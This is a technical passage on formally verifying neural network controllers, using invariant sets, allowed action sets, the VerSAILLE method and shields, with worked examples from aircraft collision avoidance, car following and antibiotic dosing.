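A failed check does not prove that a network is unsafe, because the system may never reach the states where the check fails. The network in the table reaches them only after a disturbance such as the earlier gust. If gusts of up to 0.3 can occur at every step, the allowed range shrinks by 0.3 at both ends, and this network already fails the check beyond |x| = 0.58.

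### From an invariant set to allowed actions

Let S be an invariant set that contains every allowed starting state and no unsafe state. The allowed action set A(x) consists of all actions that lead from x to a state in S under every permitted disturbance. If the network's action N(x) is in A(x) for every x in S, the system's state never leaves S. *Interval-driven discrete-time general nonlinear robust control* (2020) proves this by induction for any controller that meets the condition. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states a continuous-time version, which also requires that the controller's action change at a limited rate as the state changes.

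This condition does not involve the surrogate's action, s(x). The surrogate's proof supplies S and ensures that A(x) is never empty, since A(x) always contains s(x).

If the physics is linear and linear inequalities describe S, the allowed action sets are easy to write down. Each inequality limits the next state, and substituting the physics turns it into a linear inequality in the current state and the action. An ordinary network verifier can check these inequalities.

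### Trees whose leaves hold several actions

Allowed action sets also work for discrete actions. Suppose the only actions are −0.3 and 0.3. A tree with three leaves can list the ones that keep |x| at most 1:

- if x is above 0.58, only −0.3;
- if x is below −0.58, only 0.3;
- otherwise, both.

The earlier network switches between these actions at 0.01, and its surrogate switches at 0. The network passes this check and would pass with any threshold between −0.58 and 0.58.

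An engineer can build such a tree from a distilled one. For each leaf and each action, the engineer checks whether the action takes every state of S in the leaf's box back into S. The surrogate's own action always passes. If another action passes only in part of the box, splitting the leaf may let the tree allow it there. For each leaf that forbids any action, a network verifier then has to show that the network never gives its highest score to a forbidden action.

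Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, build trees of this kind from controllers that already list all safe actions. For a cruise-control problem, they started from a table of 300,000 lines. Standard threshold tests gave a tree with 987 nodes, and tests based on the equations of motion gave one with 11, without losing any safe action. Keeping only one action per leaf reduced the tree to three nodes, but that tree only slows the car to its minimum speed. It is safe to run but would be a poor standard for checking a network, because it excludes nearly everything a good driver does.

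Removing actions from the sets can also break guarantees other than safety. If a leaf retains only an action that keeps the system where it is, the system stays safe but may never reach its goal.

### VerSAILLE

The method VerSAILLE, by Teuber and colleagues, starts with a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are allowed in each state without choosing among them. Engineers write the envelope and the physics in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine discrete decisions with differential equations. They prove in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that every controller obeying the envelope is safe for unlimited time. Three steps connect this proof to a network:

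1. A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that is true for allowed combinations of state and action.
2. A network verifier searches the proof's invariant set for a state in which the network's action makes the formula false.
3. If no such state exists, the envelope's safety guarantee also holds for the network.

The theorem behind step 3 covers networks with almost any common type of unit. Its proof shows by induction that every run of the network is also one of the envelope's possible runs, all of which are safe.

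*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a simple example. A car must keep its position p above 0, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The invariant set is p > 0, and a velocity is allowed if p + Tv > 0. If T is half a second and the car is at 2 metres, any velocity above −4 metres per second is allowed. The verifier must show that the network's velocity satisfies p + Tv > 0 for every positive p.

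Realistic envelopes are harder to check because braking distance grows with the square of speed, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a verifier that encloses each curve between straight segments and then checks every apparent violation exactly.

In the cruise-control example, the invariant set contains all states in which full braking would still prevent a collision. With a braking strength of 100 in the model's units, a car closing at speed 25 needs a distance of about 3.1 to stop, so at a distance of 5 it is still in the set. If it coasts until the next decision, 0.1 time units later, the distance falls to 2.5, which is too short to stop in, so the envelope forbids coasting.

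One network, with four layers of 64 units, output forbidden actions for about 3% of its inputs, and a wrong action near this state led to a simulated crash. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the practice runs in the regions where it had failed. It then passed everywhere except at distances below 0.08, where a backup brake would have to take over. Each analysis took between 47 seconds and five minutes. A tool that computes reachable sets needed almost 12 minutes to prove that the system stays safe for 0.1 seconds when it starts from 0.009% of the states, and three other tools reached no result.

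### Aircraft and cars

For the vertical collision-avoidance networks, Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. Two of the eight cases passed, taking 17 and 21 minutes. The other six took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours each, because the verifier listed every region in which the network gives a forbidden instruction. It found between 5,259 and 49,428 such regions per case. Finding the first one took between 2 and 83 minutes. These networks have 270 units, the most the method had handled by then.

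The two proofs leave out one output, "clear of conflict", which tells the pilot that no manoeuvre is needed. This is a serious omission. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, 2019) had checked similar networks against a similar rule, which allows an instruction if the aircraft can follow it for one second and still avoid a collision by then following a stronger or opposite instruction. They ran 42,032 queries in 11 hours and found 3,957 violations, most of them involving "clear of conflict".

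Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to networks that control a car following another car and choose between braking, keeping the same speed and accelerating. Braking is always allowed. The other two actions are allowed only if the car could still stop in time by braking from the next decision onwards, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can.

One of these networks, with two layers of 16 units, had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs from random starts behind a braking car. In 1.9 hours, the verifier found 11,059 regions where the network chooses an action the proof forbids. Simulations from one state in each region produced 8,713 crashes.

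In 40 of those simulations, the car would have crashed even with full braking, which the proof rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator's time steps were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps. The simulator's default "brake" action also did not match the model. It lowered a target speed that could still be above the car's current speed, so "braking" could make the car accelerate. Prebet and colleagues trained new networks whose actions set the acceleration directly. An assessor therefore has to check that each output has the same physical effect on the machine as in the proof.

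If a network fails the check, the same sets can restrict it while it runs. A program called a shield removes the forbidden actions and takes the remaining action that the network rates highest. The safety guarantee applies to the network and the shield together. An earlier network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs behind a braking car without the shield, and in none with it.

### A network that doses an antibiotic

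*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach for a network that sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. A dose is allowed if the current concentration plus the peak the dose would cause on its own stays within the limit. The interval between doses is long enough for earlier doses to have passed their peaks, so their contribution can only fall. The total therefore stays within the limit however many doses follow.

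They proved this argument in the proof assistant Rocq, which can handle the exponential curves of absorption and elimination. The remaining condition on the network is linear in the concentration and the dose, so they could check it with the ordinary verifier Marabou. This condition is not linear for every system.

The guarantee has some gaps. When the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the verifier checks only that the dose is below a tiny threshold, which the paper treats as zero. Rocq accepts Marabou's result without a certificate to check, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof. The property concerns only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no drug would pass. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

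### Covering the network's possible actions cell by cell

The reverse approach starts with the actions that the network might take and then checks whether they are safe. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, did this for vertical collision avoidance:

1. Divide the state space into cells, and use a network verifier to find every instruction that the network could give somewhere in each cell. Split cells with several possible instructions until they reach a minimum size.
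2. Assume that the network always gives the worst of the possible instructions, and that each outcome leads to the worst cell it could reach.
3. Compute the highest probability of a near mid-air collision from each cell, and split cells further where these assumptions have a large effect.

The resulting map from cells to sets of instructions is a kind of surrogate, but a proof about it does carry over to the network, because the network's instruction is always in the set. Suppose the network in the two-action example switches at 0.01, and the cells are 0.1 wide. Only the cell from 0 to 0.1 can have both actions in its set, and from there the next state lies between −0.3 and 0.42. The other cells within |x| ≤ 0.5 lead to states within 0.3 of zero, so the network is safe.

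Katz and colleagues proved that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 6.05% from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The computation took about 10 days on nine processor cores. The bound is high partly because they modeled pilots pessimistically, as responding a second late and accelerating in the wrong direction 20% of the time. Coarse cells also inflate such bounds. In a simplified version of the problem, the bound was 100% with 340,000 cells and 2.7% with 12 million.

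An earlier version, in Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), checked only whether a collision was possible. It proved networks safe for limited accelerations and turn rates, but wider limits made collisions possible. Probabilities are more informative in such cases, because a possible collision may still be extremely unlikely.

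The cell method does not need an invariant set, and it can give a useful result for a network that is not perfectly safe. It also follows the network's own runs, while the rule used by Julian and colleagues can flag states that the network never reaches, as Katz and colleagues point out. But retraining the network means repeating the whole closed-loop computation, whereas an envelope needs only one proof. The number of cells can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which rules out camera images.

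### Finding an invariant set with enough slack

VerSAILLE and *Vancomycert* derive the allowed actions from the physics. A distilled surrogate can define them instead only if its proof supplies an invariant set that leaves the network some choice.

A smaller invariant set can be better than the largest one. Suppose the controller in the running example can push by at most 0.15. The largest invariant set is then |x| ≤ 0.75, because beyond 0.75 even a full push cannot stop |x| from growing. At x = 0.75 the only allowed action is exactly −0.15, which hardly any network would output. With the smaller set |x| ≤ 0.5, the network may output anything from −0.15 to −0.10 at x = 0.5, and it has fewer states to get right.

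Sometimes no invariant set exists. For example, if the controller can push by at most 0.3 and gusts can exceed 0.25 at every step, the controller can't guarantee staying in any set of states. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) studies when this happens in linear systems.

A surrogate with a proof for a fixed number of steps does not supply an invariant set either. With pushes of at most 0.15, a system at 0.95 can stay safe for one step by moving to 0.99, but it then passes 1 even with a full push. The system can stay safe for one step from states up to 0.96 and for two steps from states up to 0.92, and this bound falls toward 0.75 as the number of steps grows. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) notes that such finite-step sets are generally not invariant and do not yield a controller that is safe forever.

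An engineer can still use the surrogate's reachable sets to define the allowed actions for each step, but these sets may be so tight that they exclude safe actions. The surrogate −0.7x moves all states from within 0.5 of zero to within 0.25. To do the same, the network must output an action between −0.85 and −0.35 at x = 0.5. The network −0.4x is safe but outputs −0.2, so it fails the check. Wider sets for the later steps would let it pass, but the guarantee would still end with the last step.

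Reachable sets can sometimes lead to a lasting guarantee. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses reachable sets over a finite time to establish an invariant set, and proves that the corresponding envelope meets a safety specification in differential dynamic logic. VerSAILLE needs such a proof as its starting point.
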